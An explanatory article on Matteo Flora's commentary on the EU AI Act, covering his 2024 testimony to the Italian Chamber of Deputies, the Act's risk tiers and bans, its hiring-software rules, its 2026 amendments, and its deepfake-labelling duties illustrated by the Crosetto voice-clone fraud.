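# Matteo Flora's commentary on the EU AI Act and its risk-based approach

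## Matteo Flora and the EU AI Act

Matteo Flora is an Italian entrepreneur, adjunct professor and broadcaster who comments on technology and its rules, chiefly in the online programme "Ciao Internet!". His subjects include the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act takes a risk-based approach, so duties grow with the danger a use of AI poses to health, safety or fundamental rights. A few uses are illegal, some are legal under strict conditions, and most carry no new duties. EU legislators passed the Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026, so a deadline that Flora quoted correctly in 2025 may now be wrong.

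### Roles and interests

Flora founded The Fool, an Italian company that has managed reputations and digital assets since 2008, according to The Org's *Matteo Flora*, a business directory profile. He also co-founded 42 Law Firm and is a partner there, according to the biography that opens his *Indagine conoscitiva sul rapporto tra Intelligenza Artificiale e mondo del lavoro* (2024), a written submission to the Italian Chamber of Deputies. The biography lists three other businesses he co-founded: LT42 in legal technology, The Magician in advocacy and crisis management, and 40 Degrees in influencer marketing. Flora also presides over PermessoNegato, a non-profit association that supports victims of non-consensual pornography.

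Flora's teaching has moved towards AI. In January 2024 he listed his subjects as corporate reputation, cybersecurity and data-driven strategy. A later biography, for a panel at the Trieste Next festival, lists "AI and Superintelligence Safety" at the European School of Economics, generative AI at the design school IAAD and corporate reputation at the University of Pavia. These are adjunct posts, which in Italy are contracts to teach a course rather than permanent chairs.

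Flora presents "Intelligenze Artificiali", a weekly slot on the Mediaset news channel TgCom24. In early 2024 he also edited a weekly page on AI for the newspaper Il Riformista.

Flora has a commercial interest in the AI Act. 42 Law Firm advises on digital matters, and Flora advertises it in the text beneath episodes of "Ciao Internet!". Giuseppe Vaciago, another partner and a guest on the programme, specialises in corporate criminal law and new technologies, according to his We Make Future speaker's biography, *Giuseppe Vaciago*. A firm like this gains clients when companies take the Act seriously and find it hard to follow on their own. Flora also told the deputies that he trains company staff to use generative AI, and the Act obliges companies to attend to their staff's AI literacy, meaning their ability to use AI systems with some understanding.

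It is harder to say which way these interests would bias an opinion. Complicated rules bring work to lawyers and trainers, but companies that pay for advice on reputation or advocacy may want fewer rules. The interests most likely affect emphasis, because someone who sells help with a law has a reason to present it as important and urgent. Claims about fines and deadlines therefore need checking against the legal text, as they would from any adviser. PermessoNegato gives Flora a different kind of stake, since the Act now bans AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent.

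### The record of Flora's views

Most of Flora's public commentary on the Act is spoken. "Ciao Internet!" consists of YouTube videos, also available as audio on podcast platforms, and Flora supplies a short description for each. He has also discussed the Act in television interviews, a parliamentary submission, panel discussions and comments in the press.

The submission is the only long written text. Flora prepared it for a hearing on 10 January 2024 before the Chamber's labour committee, which was studying the effect of generative AI on jobs. It is seven pages long and mentions the AI Act once, in passing. The date beside the signature is 10 January 2023, which is clearly an error because the text cites events from the end of that year. In the closing line, Flora asks the deputies to work out which part of the speech generative AI had written. He put his name to the whole text, so the positions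 are his, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on the exact wording because AI wrote part of it.

Short descriptions, such as television listings, are weaker evidence. The entry for 3 February 2024 in TGCom24's *Intelligenze artificiali* (2024) gives only the name of the guest, the entrepreneur Simona Voglino Levy. The title of a more relevant episode from the same series, dated 29 November, refers to Europe changing its rules on AI. The guest is Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament and one of the two rapporteurs who steered the Act through it. The listing omits the year, but the amendments date from November 2025, so Flora questioned one of the Act's main negotiators within days of the Commission's proposal to change it. The listing doesn't show whether Flora thought the change wise. The programme for the Trieste panel lists Flora and Benifei together on Saturday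 27 September, a date that fits 2025, but their joint appearance doesn't show that Flora agreed with him.

In spring 2025 the Italian news agency Adnkronos published a potentially misleading teaser for Flora's comment on the €200 million fine that Meta received over its "pay or consent" system. The fine came under the Digital Markets Act, a separate EU law on competition among the largest platforms. The teaser's next sentence contains a warning about a risk to the economic sustainability of much of the European web. The Italian wording leaves it unclear whether the risk comes from the fine or from Meta's system, and whether the judgement is Flora's or the editor's.

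A description that Flora wrote is better than that. It establishes the topic and the date, and if it contains a flat assertion, Flora chose to present it to listeners. But it leaves out qualifications made later in the episode, and it may present a guest's argument as if it were Flora's. An episode may also discuss at length a provision that its description never names, so an omission proves nothing. For these reasons, the original video, a transcript or Flora's own site is stronger evidence than a short description on a podcast platform.

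### How the Act became law

The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Contissa, Galli and colleagues noted in *Il regolamento europeo sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2021) that the draft already contained a legal definition of AI and a method for deciding which systems count as high-risk. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, then worked out their own versions, and their negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023. Eunews, an Italian news site on EU affairs, reported that the agreement kept a scale of four risk levels.

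Parliament approved the text in Strasbourg on 13 March 2024, with 523 votes in favour, 46 against and 49 abstentions, according to the technology site Androidblog. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, dates the signature to 13 June 2024 and publication to 12 July. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

Flora's hearing in January 2024 took place about a month after the political agreement on the Act and two months before the vote. The outline of the deal was public by then, but the Act was not yet law.

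### Four levels of risk

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out the law as a pyramid with four levels.

The highest level, unacceptable risk, covers the practices the Act prohibits. An employer's use of software to read emotions from office workers' faces falls into this category, because the Act forbids emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons.

The next tier down is high risk, which includes software that sorts job applicants' CVs. Companies may sell and employers may use such software, but the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) must first show that it meets requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. The employer, as deployer, also has duties, including assigning someone to oversee the system.

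Limited-risk systems are subject to transparency duties. Customer-service chatbots are in this category because people should know that they are dealing with a machine. The category also includes deepfakes, which are images or recordings that AI has made or altered and that would falsely appear authentic.

The bottom level, minimal risk, covers the great majority of AI systems, and the Act adds no obligations for them. Unlocking a phone with one's face is an everyday example. The European Commission says this kind of one-to-one check stays unregulated because it poses no significant risk to fundamental rights.

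A system's risk level depends mostly on its purpose and much less on its technology. A phone's face unlock compares one face with one stored template. A system that picks people out of a crowd also recognises faces, but it counts as high-risk, and police may use one live in public spaces only under narrow exceptions. It is therefore wrong to say without qualification that the Act bans or permits facial recognition.

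The pyramid also simplifies the law. The Act's articles set out prohibited practices and high-risk systems as classes, but "limited" and "minimal" risk are the Commission's shorthand for what remains. One system can also fall under two sets of rules. For example, a chatbot that screens job candidates has to meet both the high-risk requirements and the transparency duties.

General-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and be part of many products, fit none of the four risk levels. Negotiators added separate duties for them after the Commission's proposal. Eunews (2024) reported that the text agreed by February 2024 required developers of the strongest models to prepare technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish summaries of their training content.

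### The timetable in December 2026

The Act's duties begin in stages. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the following dates, which include the changes legislators made in July 2026.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; deadline for national authorities and penalties |
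| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of these, of the prohibitions and of the rules on AI literacy and general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; end of the extra time for older generative systems to mark their output |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI systems |
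| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the sensitive areas of Annex III, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices |

In early December 2026, all nine prohibitions and the duties on transparency and general-purpose models apply, but the requirements for high-risk systems, which make up most of the Act, do not.

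Under the original 2024 text, the duties for Annex III systems would have started on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The European Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025 in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Parliament and the Council turned them into law with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. Providers of Annex III systems gained sixteen more months to comply, and makers of regulated products gained twelve.

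The legislators' main reason for postponing the August 2026 date was that the technical standards and some of the national authorities were not ready. In May 2023 the Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards for high-risk systems, and they missed the deadline of August 2025. The standards are voluntary, but a provider that follows them gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start from the assumption that the system complies. Without them, each company has to work out for itself how much accuracy or human oversight the law requires. Some governments had also been slow to set up the authorities that would check compliance. In the recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, the European Union argued that the added costs of keeping the August 2026 date would have outweighed the benefits.

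The delay also moves the cut-off for exempting systems already on sale. The Act exempts a high-risk system that reached the market before the duties begin, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. The exemption also covers further units of the same type and model. A provider that launches a CV-sorting tool in the autumn of 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged after 2 December 2027 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the first timetable, the same tool would have had to comply from its launch. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, and the prohibitions apply regardless of launch date.

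Besides changing deadlines, the 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps decide whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk, and moved machinery from the Act's direct requirements to its own sectoral law. They also relaxed the requirement that companies ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Companies must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. Advice on staff training from before July 2026, whether from Flora or anyone else, describes a stricter duty than the one now in force.

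## Flora's 2024 testimony, the risk categories and the bans

### What Flora told the deputies

Flora organised the written submission for the hearing of 10 January 2024 around two words, "skilling" and "alignment". The first half is about people losing the work through which they learn a profession, and the second is about controlling AI systems that outperform people.

Flora began with a warning by Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, that AI risked replacing the human intellect. He thought she was right about the substance but wrong to treat it as a future possibility, because the change had already started. He took the term "digital interns" from Stefano Quintarelli, a former member of parliament, for systems that are capable but make mistakes and need supervision. These systems do the tasks that companies used to give to beginners.

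Flora's figures came mostly from surveys. He cited ResumeBuilder, a CV-writing website, for the claim that 37% of American business leaders had replaced some workers with AI in 2023 and that 44% expected AI-related layoffs in 2024. The activities most affected were customer service (62%), summarising meetings or documents (57%) and research (52%). In a report by Asana, which sells work-management software, employees estimated that AI could already take over 29% of tasks. Flora also cited a range attributed to the United Nations, in which office and administrative jobs make up 19.6% to 30.4% of the world's workforce. The survey figures are weak support for his conclusion that a radical transformation was under way, because they are based on what managers and employees told companies with products to sell, not on counts of lost jobs.

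Flora's best argument, which doesn't depend on the figures, is that people learn a profession by making and correcting mistakes in junior jobs. If AI does the junior work, fewer people get the practice they need to develop good judgement. So even an AI system that can't replace an experienced professional may remove the work through which people become one. He proposed that companies continuously invest in retraining, in both technical and broader skills, instead of waiting for trained people to apply. He did not explain how retraining would make up for the lost practice.

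In the second half, Flora predicted that AI would soon surpass people in particular fields, such as medicine, physics and finance, long before any system surpassed them at everything. He asks students how a dog can teach its owner, with humans in the role of the dog. Alignment means making AI act in line with human aims, and "superalignment" means keeping it consistent with human values when it is more capable than the people in charge of it.

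Flora recommended regular checks on AI systems, human oversight, more research, better education and a standing dialogue between AI specialists and experts in ethics, philosophy and the social sciences. He also asked for "Stati Generali dell'IA", a national convention on AI that would cover ethics, the economy, schools, supervision and funding. He gave no costs or deadlines and did not name a body to run it.

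Flora mentioned the AI Act briefly in the passage on regular checks, saying that the EU had already used it to address continuous monitoring and review. This is correct for high-risk systems, which providers and employers must monitor in use, but not for AI in general. Flora did not mention the risk levels, the bans or the rules on hiring software.

Those rules would not have solved the problem he described. The Act regulates AI used to evaluate workers and job applicants, but it doesn't stop a company from using software to do its junior staff's work.

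### Other statements from 2021 to 2024

No other dated statement by Flora about the risk levels or the bans is known from the years between the Commission's proposal and the Act's entry into force. He may well have discussed them on his newspaper page or in his television slot. Without an earlier opinion, it is impossible to tell whether his assessment changed as the Act's text changed.

Flora came closest to giving a view on the risk-based approach in June 2026, in an episode description on Audible that compared the Act with a new American scheme for government access to advanced models before release. He wrote that in Europe the bottleneck is on use, with general rules based on risk and rights. That is a fair description of the bans and the high-risk list, which depend mainly on what a system is for, but it doesn't show whether Flora thinks they are good rules.

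### Why hiring software is high-risk

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk because of its role in a regulated product or because its purpose appears in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

The employment entry includes software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. It also includes systems that help decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to someone's behaviour or personal traits, or monitor performance. Legislators included these systems because, according to Recital 57, they can seriously affect people's careers and livelihoods and can repeat old patterns of discrimination, for example against women, disabled people or certain age groups.

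Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
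- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate things like their performance, reliability or behaviour. The provider makes the initial judgement and must document it. The boundaries were still unsettled in mid-2026, when the Commission was taking comments until 23 June on draft guidelines for classifying high-risk systems (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter*).

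Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which is a check against the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission, the requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider must repeat the assessment after any substantial change to the system, enter the system in a public EU database and report serious incidents. Providers of hiring software do the assessment themselves, with no outside inspector.

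An employer that uses a high-risk AI system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and put a suitably equipped person in charge of oversight. Any input data the employer supplies must be relevant and sufficiently representative. The employer must tell employees and their representatives about the system before introducing it at work. It must also tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them and, on request, clearly explain certain decisions.

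A private company that uses a hiring tool generally doesn't have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights. That duty falls on public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies using AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. In *Diritti fondamentali, rischio, autoreferenzialità, obblighi datoriali (incerti) nell'AI Act*, Peluso (2025) considered employers' duties under the Act uncertain and argued that the legislators had not clearly balanced the competing interests.

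### The bans in Article 5

Article 5 now contains nine prohibitions, each with conditions. In simplified form, it bans:

- manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques in ways that cause significant harm;
- causing such harm by exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation;
- social scoring;
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits;
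- collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation;
- identifying people remotely and in real time in public spaces for law enforcement, with exceptions;
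- generating intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

The exceptions can be substantial. A member state may allow live facial recognition for 16 kinds of serious crime, for finding missing people and certain victims, and for preventing a terrorist attack or a threat to life. A judge or an independent authority must authorise each use. In an emergency, police may start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours and delete the results if it is refused.

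The ban on social scoring originally applied only to public authorities, according to the Camera dei deputati's *Legge sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2021), a parliamentary dossier on the Commission's proposal. The final version, widened during the negotiations, also covers private companies. Presno Linera (2025), in *The prohibition of Artificial Intelligence systems that evaluate and classify people*, traced the reason to Recital 31, which warns that scoring may exclude certain groups and violate human dignity.

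The ban on social scoring applies only when a score based on social behaviour or personal characteristics leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. A bank may therefore still score a loan applicant on past repayments. A welfare office that cut someone's benefits because of a score based on their social media activity would probably break the law.

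The emotion ban is the most relevant to employers. Eunews (2025) reported when the first prohibitions took effect that it covers voice analysis as well as cameras. The Commission reads the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so software that infers mood from the wording of an email is not covered. Monitoring a pilot's tiredness remains legal because its purpose is safety.

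### Three tools in one hiring process

Suppose a logistics company in Bologna buys three AI tools to help it hire a warehouse planner. One ranks the CVs, another analyses candidates' faces and voices during video interviews for signs of enthusiasm, and the third drafts the job advertisement.

The CV-ranking tool is high-risk because Annex III covers filtering applications and evaluating candidates, and a ranking affects who gets an interview. The tool also profiles applicants, since it uses personal data to predict how well each would do the job. The provider therefore could not avoid the high-risk classification by arguing that the tool only does preparatory work and a recruiter makes the final choice. The company may use the tool, but the company and the provider will both have the duties described above once these begin in December 2027.

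The company may not use the interview tool. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret "workplace" to include candidates during selection, even though they don't work there yet. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, but a company would be unwise to assume the Court will disagree with them. The safety exception doesn't apply, because enthusiasm in an interview is not a safety matter. The candidates' consent wouldn't make the tool legal either.

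The drafting tool is probably minimal-risk, apart from separate rules on marking AI-generated text, because it doesn't evaluate anyone or choose who sees the advertisement. This isn't certain, because Annex III introduces its list of recruitment tasks with "in particular", so the list isn't complete. A cautious provider might treat the tool as part of recruitment and document why Article 6(3) exempts it. If the provider later adds a feature that selects who sees the advertisement online, the tool becomes high-risk, because Annex III names targeted job advertisements.

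Gil Gasiola, in *Rebuilding the pyramid*, argued that exempted systems form a separate level, "non-high risk", which the Commission's pyramid leaves out. They escape the main high-risk requirements but, unlike minimal-risk systems, must follow some rules. The difference hardly matters to the company in Bologna, but it determines whether the provider must write and keep a legal assessment.

### Whether the Act weakens people's rights

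In *Fiducia nelle istituzioni*, the Italian lawyer Enrico Pelino (2024) argued that the AI Act is in some respects a step backwards for citizens' rights. He compared it with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 privacy law, which gives people a long list of rights, access to the courts and compensation for damage. The AI Act gives them only a right to complain and a right to an explanation, and Pelino found both too narrow.

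Under the GDPR, someone who complains to an authority can expect to hear back within three months. The AI Act sets no such deadline and treats the complaint much like a report of a faulty product. It has no article on going to court, although Parliament proposed one in 2023, and none on compensation. A separate directive on AI liability was meant to make damages easier to claim, but it had stalled when Pelino wrote, and the Commission has since withdrawn it.

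The right to an explanation applies only to Annex III systems, and only to "decisions", which the Act doesn't define. As Pelino pointed out, people tend to follow a machine's recommendation, so recommending is hard to distinguish from deciding. A rejected applicant can ask the employer for an explanation, but not the company that built the software.

Pelino also found many gaps in the bans, and emotion recognition was his main example. In Recital 44, the legislators doubted that it works reliably, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures. Yet they banned it only at work and in education and left most other uses legal as high-risk. Parliament's position of June 2023, which passed by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, would also have banned it in policing and border control, according to *IP, IT e data protection*. Pelino's deeper objection is that reading emotions,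 even accurately, intrudes into the last private place a person has.

The Act adds to the GDPR without removing any of the rights it already gave applicants. The new right to an explanation also reaches further in one respect. The GDPR's rule covers decisions made solely by automated means, while the Act's can apply when a recruiter makes the final choice with the help of a ranking. The Court of Justice narrowed this difference in its *Schufa* judgment of December 2023, which treated a credit score as an automated decision where a lender relies heavily on it.

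The Act also protects people who never complain. Most rejected applicants don't know that software ranked them, so a right they can use only if they know is of little use to them. Testing a tool for bias before sale helps them even if they never find out, though providers of hiring tools do this testing themselves.

Pelino accepted that other laws can fill many of the gaps, but thought it a failure that people have to turn to those laws. "Step backwards" is therefore too strong if it means that people lost rights they had. But he is right that the remedies are limited for a law that claims to put people at its centre.

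### Whether the Act is really risk-based

The legal scholar Martin Ebers supports risk-based regulation but argues that important parts of the Act don't follow it. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. In his view, legislators should therefore have estimated both from evidence, weighed them against the benefits of each use, and set duties to match. He thinks they instead mostly drew up lists through political bargaining. When preparing the proposal, the Commission had admitted that good evidence of harm from AI was scarce.

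Ebers thinks the lists cover both too much and too little. A program that only removes duplicate job applications falls within a high-risk area, and its provider has to show that it qualifies for an exemption. A health app that doesn't legally count as a medical device may escape the high-risk rules even if it could hurt patients. The definition of AI is also so broad that simple, predictable software can face the same requirements as machine learning, which is harder to predict. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, in *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly criticised the draft for basing its categories on broad fields of application.

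One reason to set the levels in advance, according to Gil Gasiola, is that the definition of AI covers so much harmless software that applying the same duties to all of it would be disproportionate. The levels reserve the heavier duties for uses that legislators consider dangerous. A fixed list is also easier to apply. If every system needed its own risk assessment, a company selling a CV-ranking tool could argue that its product was safer than the others, and an authority would have to disprove it.

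The reply is more convincing for CV-ranking tools, where the danger of discrimination is easy to see and similar across employers, than for the duplicate-removing program, whose provider has to do paperwork that barely improves safety. Ebers does not want to scrap the Act. The Commission can amend Annex III and the conditions for exemption, and he wants it to base those changes on evidence and give more weight to benefits.

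Ebers also doubts that a scale of risk suits fundamental rights. Rejecting an applicant because of her ethnic origin is illegal even if the software rarely does it. However, anti-discrimination law still applies in full to a tool that has passed its conformity assessment, which weakens this objection. In his 2026 description, Flora mentions risk and rights together as the basis of the European rules but doesn't discuss any tension between them. He has no documented response to Ebers or Pelino.

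## Deepfake fraud and the duty to label synthetic content

### The Crosetto fraud

In February 2025 Flora and Giuseppe Vaciago, his partner at 42 Law Firm, devoted an episode of "Ciao Internet!" to a fraud that used an imitation of Italian defence minister Guido Crosetto's voice. The callers asked wealthy business people to send money to foreign bank accounts and promised that the Bank of Italy would repay them, according to nss magazine. The pretext was a ransom for Italian journalists held in the Middle East.

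The reported targets included the Del Vecchio family, of the eyewear group EssilorLuxottica, and Marco Tronchetti Provera of the tyre maker Pirelli. Some targets filed complaints with prosecutors in Milan, and Crosetto warned the public on X. Massimo Moratti, a former president of the football club Inter Milan, was the first to admit paying. He told the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore that everything had seemed authentic and it could have happened to anyone. La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *Il crimine informatico è servito* put the sum at one million euros. Police later traced the money to a Dutch account and froze it.

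There is no known written record of what Flora and Vaciago concluded about the offences, the role of platforms or how to verify a voice or video. Under Italian law, taking money by deceit is fraud whether or not a machine produced the voice, and impersonating someone for gain can be a separate offence. Italy has since added a deepfake crime to its criminal code. *Lo svelamento del simulacro* (Pop, 2026) explains that this crime, Article 612-quater, punishes AI falsifications that cause the victim unjust harm. It took effect in October 2025, too late to apply to the Crosetto callers. The offence involves handing over, publishing or otherwise spreading the fake, and a private phone call may not count as any of these.

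A few seconds of audio are enough to clone a voice, according to MalpensaNews (2026), and there are hours of a minister's speeches to use. The site also cites a 456% rise in reported cases of voice cloning between 2024 and 2025, a figure from the Postal Police, Italy's cybercrime force. Without the number of cases, it is hard to know how common the fraud has become, and publicity about Crosetto may have led more victims to report it.

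Seeing the caller is no safeguard either. The engineering company Arup lost 25 million dollars after a video call with deepfaked executives. Hanging up and calling the person back on a number obtained elsewhere is a better check, because it doesn't depend on how convincing the caller is.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the AI Act contains four transparency duties. Providers owe the first two and deployers the others.

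Providers must design AI systems that converse with people so that users know, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with a machine. For phone calls, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) recommend a spoken statement at the start. Neither a distinctive tone nor a line in the terms and conditions is enough on its own. An AI agent that contacts people for someone else must also disclose whom it is acting for.

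The provider can omit the notice if it is obvious that the user is dealing with a machine. Il Sole 24 Ore's *From empathetic assistants to deepfakes* gave the support chatbot in a shopping app as an example. But the Commission limits the exception to cases where there is almost no doubt, and it lists helpdesk chatbots among the systems that need the notice, because customers may think a person wrote the replies. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, but a company that followed the newspaper's example would be taking a risk.

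Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must also mark the output in a form that software can read. They must make a means of detection available so that others can find the mark. The marking must be effective, reliable, compatible with other companies' systems and robust, as far as technically feasible. A mark is robust if it can still be detected after ordinary changes to the file and deliberate attempts to remove it.

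A text watermark works by slightly influencing the model's choice of words. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic's version adds no hidden characters and doesn't identify the user. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on marking, said that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts, and the drafters set a threshold of about 150 words. The marking duty doesn't cover standard editing tools, such as spell-checkers, or tools that don't substantially alter the user's input.

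The third duty concerns systems that read emotions or sort people by biometric features, where these are legal. Deployers must tell the people exposed to them. The law firm bpv Grigorescu gives the example of a shop whose advertising screens use cameras to guess the age and gender of passers-by. The shop must put up a notice that people will see before they come within range of the cameras.

Deployers must disclose deepfakes. People must be able to see or hear the disclosure without any special tool, so the provider's hidden watermark doesn't satisfy this duty. For audio, the code of practice suggests a short warning such as "This recording contains an AI-generated voice", repeated at intervals in long recordings. Makers of art, satire and fiction must also disclose deepfakes, but they may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A film with an AI-generated historical figure could carry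 the disclosure in its opening or closing credits.

Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, news organisations that sign the code may rely on their existing editorial procedures for this. AI wrote part of Flora's 2024 submission to parliament, but the submission would probably need no label today if he reviewed it before signing.

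### The rules in December 2026

All four duties now apply in full, since the extra time for older generative systems ran out on 2 December. Systems launched on or after 2 August had to mark their output from the start, as Lewis Silkin explained in *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), and deployers never had extra time to label deepfakes. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

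The code of practice turns the duties on marking, deepfakes and published text into practical measures. Signing is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate, so signatories can use its measures to show that they comply. Other companies must convince the authorities that their own methods are good enough. The code includes free icons for labelling content, which deployers may replace with an equivalent label.

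In the 2026 amendments, the European Union noted that signing such a code has limited legal effect and, unlike meeting the technical standards for high-risk systems, doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

### The same fraud under today's rules

The Crosetto fraud did not breach Article 50, because the article did not yet apply. If the callers tried again today, the cloned voice would count as a deepfake, since it resembles a real person and falsely appears authentic, and the callers would count as deployers. The Act exempts purely personal, non-professional use, but a gang that regularly makes money from fraud could hardly claim that exemption. The Act would apply even if they worked from outside the EU, because they would be directing the audio at people in Italy.

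The labelling duty would require fraudsters to disclose that the voice they use is artificial, which would ruin the fraud. People already prepared to risk prison have little reason to worry about an administrative fine for a missing label.

The company that makes the voice-cloning tool is easier to regulate because it has a product to sell. It would have to mark the audio as synthetic. If the software conducted the conversation itself, rather than changing a human caller's voice, the company would also have to design it to identify itself as a machine.

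Marking would probably not have warned Moratti during the call. He had no reason to check the voice, and the Commission treats detection as something people do when they want to verify content. Phone lines also compress sound, which could damage a watermark. The guidelines make exceptions for some short-lived, real-time content, which may leave parts of a live conversation unmarked.

Marking could be more useful after the fraud. If the victim recorded the call or received a voice message, a detector might confirm that the voice was synthetic and point investigators to the company that made the tool. That company may have account or payment records. The Commission also wants detectors that can run on a person's own device. A phone could then check voice messages automatically, although the Act doesn't require phone makers to offer this.

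However, a missing mark doesn't prove that a voice is real. Free and open-source systems must comply with Article 50, but the article doesn't cover components that aren't complete AI systems, such as a voice model on its own. A technically capable criminal could use such components to build a tool that doesn't mark its output.

Platforms matter more in other kinds of fraud. MalpensaNews reported that fake videos of the chef Carlo Cracco and the influencer Chiara Ferragni have promoted non-existent investment schemes in Italy, often through social media advertisements. A social network that only carries such a video is not a deployer, so Article 50 doesn't require it to label the video. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve existing marks, and platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and illegal content. Most viewers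 will benefit from a hidden mark only if the platform reads it and displays a warning.

### Sexual deepfakes

A label does little for a woman whose face someone has put into a pornographic video, because the video can humiliate her even if viewers know it is fake. The newest prohibition in Article 5, in force since 2 December 2026, therefore targets the tools used to make such videos.

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. The Council added it to its negotiating position in March 2026, and Parliament included a similar ban on non-consensual intimate content, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

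A provider breaks the law by selling a system intended to create this material, such as a "nudifier" app that undresses people in photographs. A general image generator can also be illegal if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. These might include filters, training the model to refuse, and ways to report abuse. They needn't stop every attempt, but the provider must respond when it learns that people are bypassing them. Deployers break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material.

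For adults, the ban covers realistic images, video and audio of identifiable people that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. It doesn't cover cartoonish depictions, or edits to an existing intimate picture that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown.

The Act also does little about individual users. Its exemption for purely personal activity probably means that a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate does not breach it, although the company that supplied the app may. The teenager's conduct is left to other laws, such as Italy's new deepfake offence, which could apply if he shared the picture but not if he only made it.

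PermessoNegato, the association over which Flora presides, supports people after someone has shared intimate images of them, whereas the ban aims to stop the tools from reaching users. Flora has made no known dated comment on the ban, and there are no known figures from PermessoNegato on how many of its cases involve synthetic images. Given his work there, he probably supports the ban's aim, but that work doesn't show what he thinks of the safeguards test or the gap for personal use.

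### Digital versions of the dead

There is no known dated statement by Flora for or against the labelling duties themselves. He could have discussed them at the Trieste Next festival in September 2025, where he appeared with Brando Benifei. The festival also listed as speakers Giulia Pozzi of NewsGuard Italia, part of a company that rates the reliability of news sites, and Maurizio Molinari, head of the European Parliament's Milan office. The choice of speakers suggests that the panel discussed AI and disinformation, but there is no known record of its exact subject or of Flora's remarks.

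Flora has said more about people who don't know they are talking to a machine. In an episode of 20 April 2026, he discussed an elderly woman in Shandong, China, who believes she regularly speaks to her son and that he will soon come home. The son had died a year earlier. Her grandson had commissioned an AI clone of him from the company Superbrain, which built it from photographs and videos.

In the description on Audible (2026), Flora wrote that such services turn mourning into a product. He accepted that the illusion may seem kind but argued that it prevents people from working through their grief and feeds a market without clear rules. He cited no evidence there for the psychological claim. He also asked who decides when the lie ends, and where consolation becomes deception.

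If a company offered this service in Italy, Article 50 would answer part of that question. The company would have to design the clone to tell the mother, and not just the grandson who ordered it, that she was talking to a machine. The Commission expects repeated reminders where a system deals with vulnerable people or encourages emotional attachment. The grandson would not have to label the clone, because his use is personal. The mother's protection under the Act would therefore depend entirely on the company, and complying would stop its product from working as intended.

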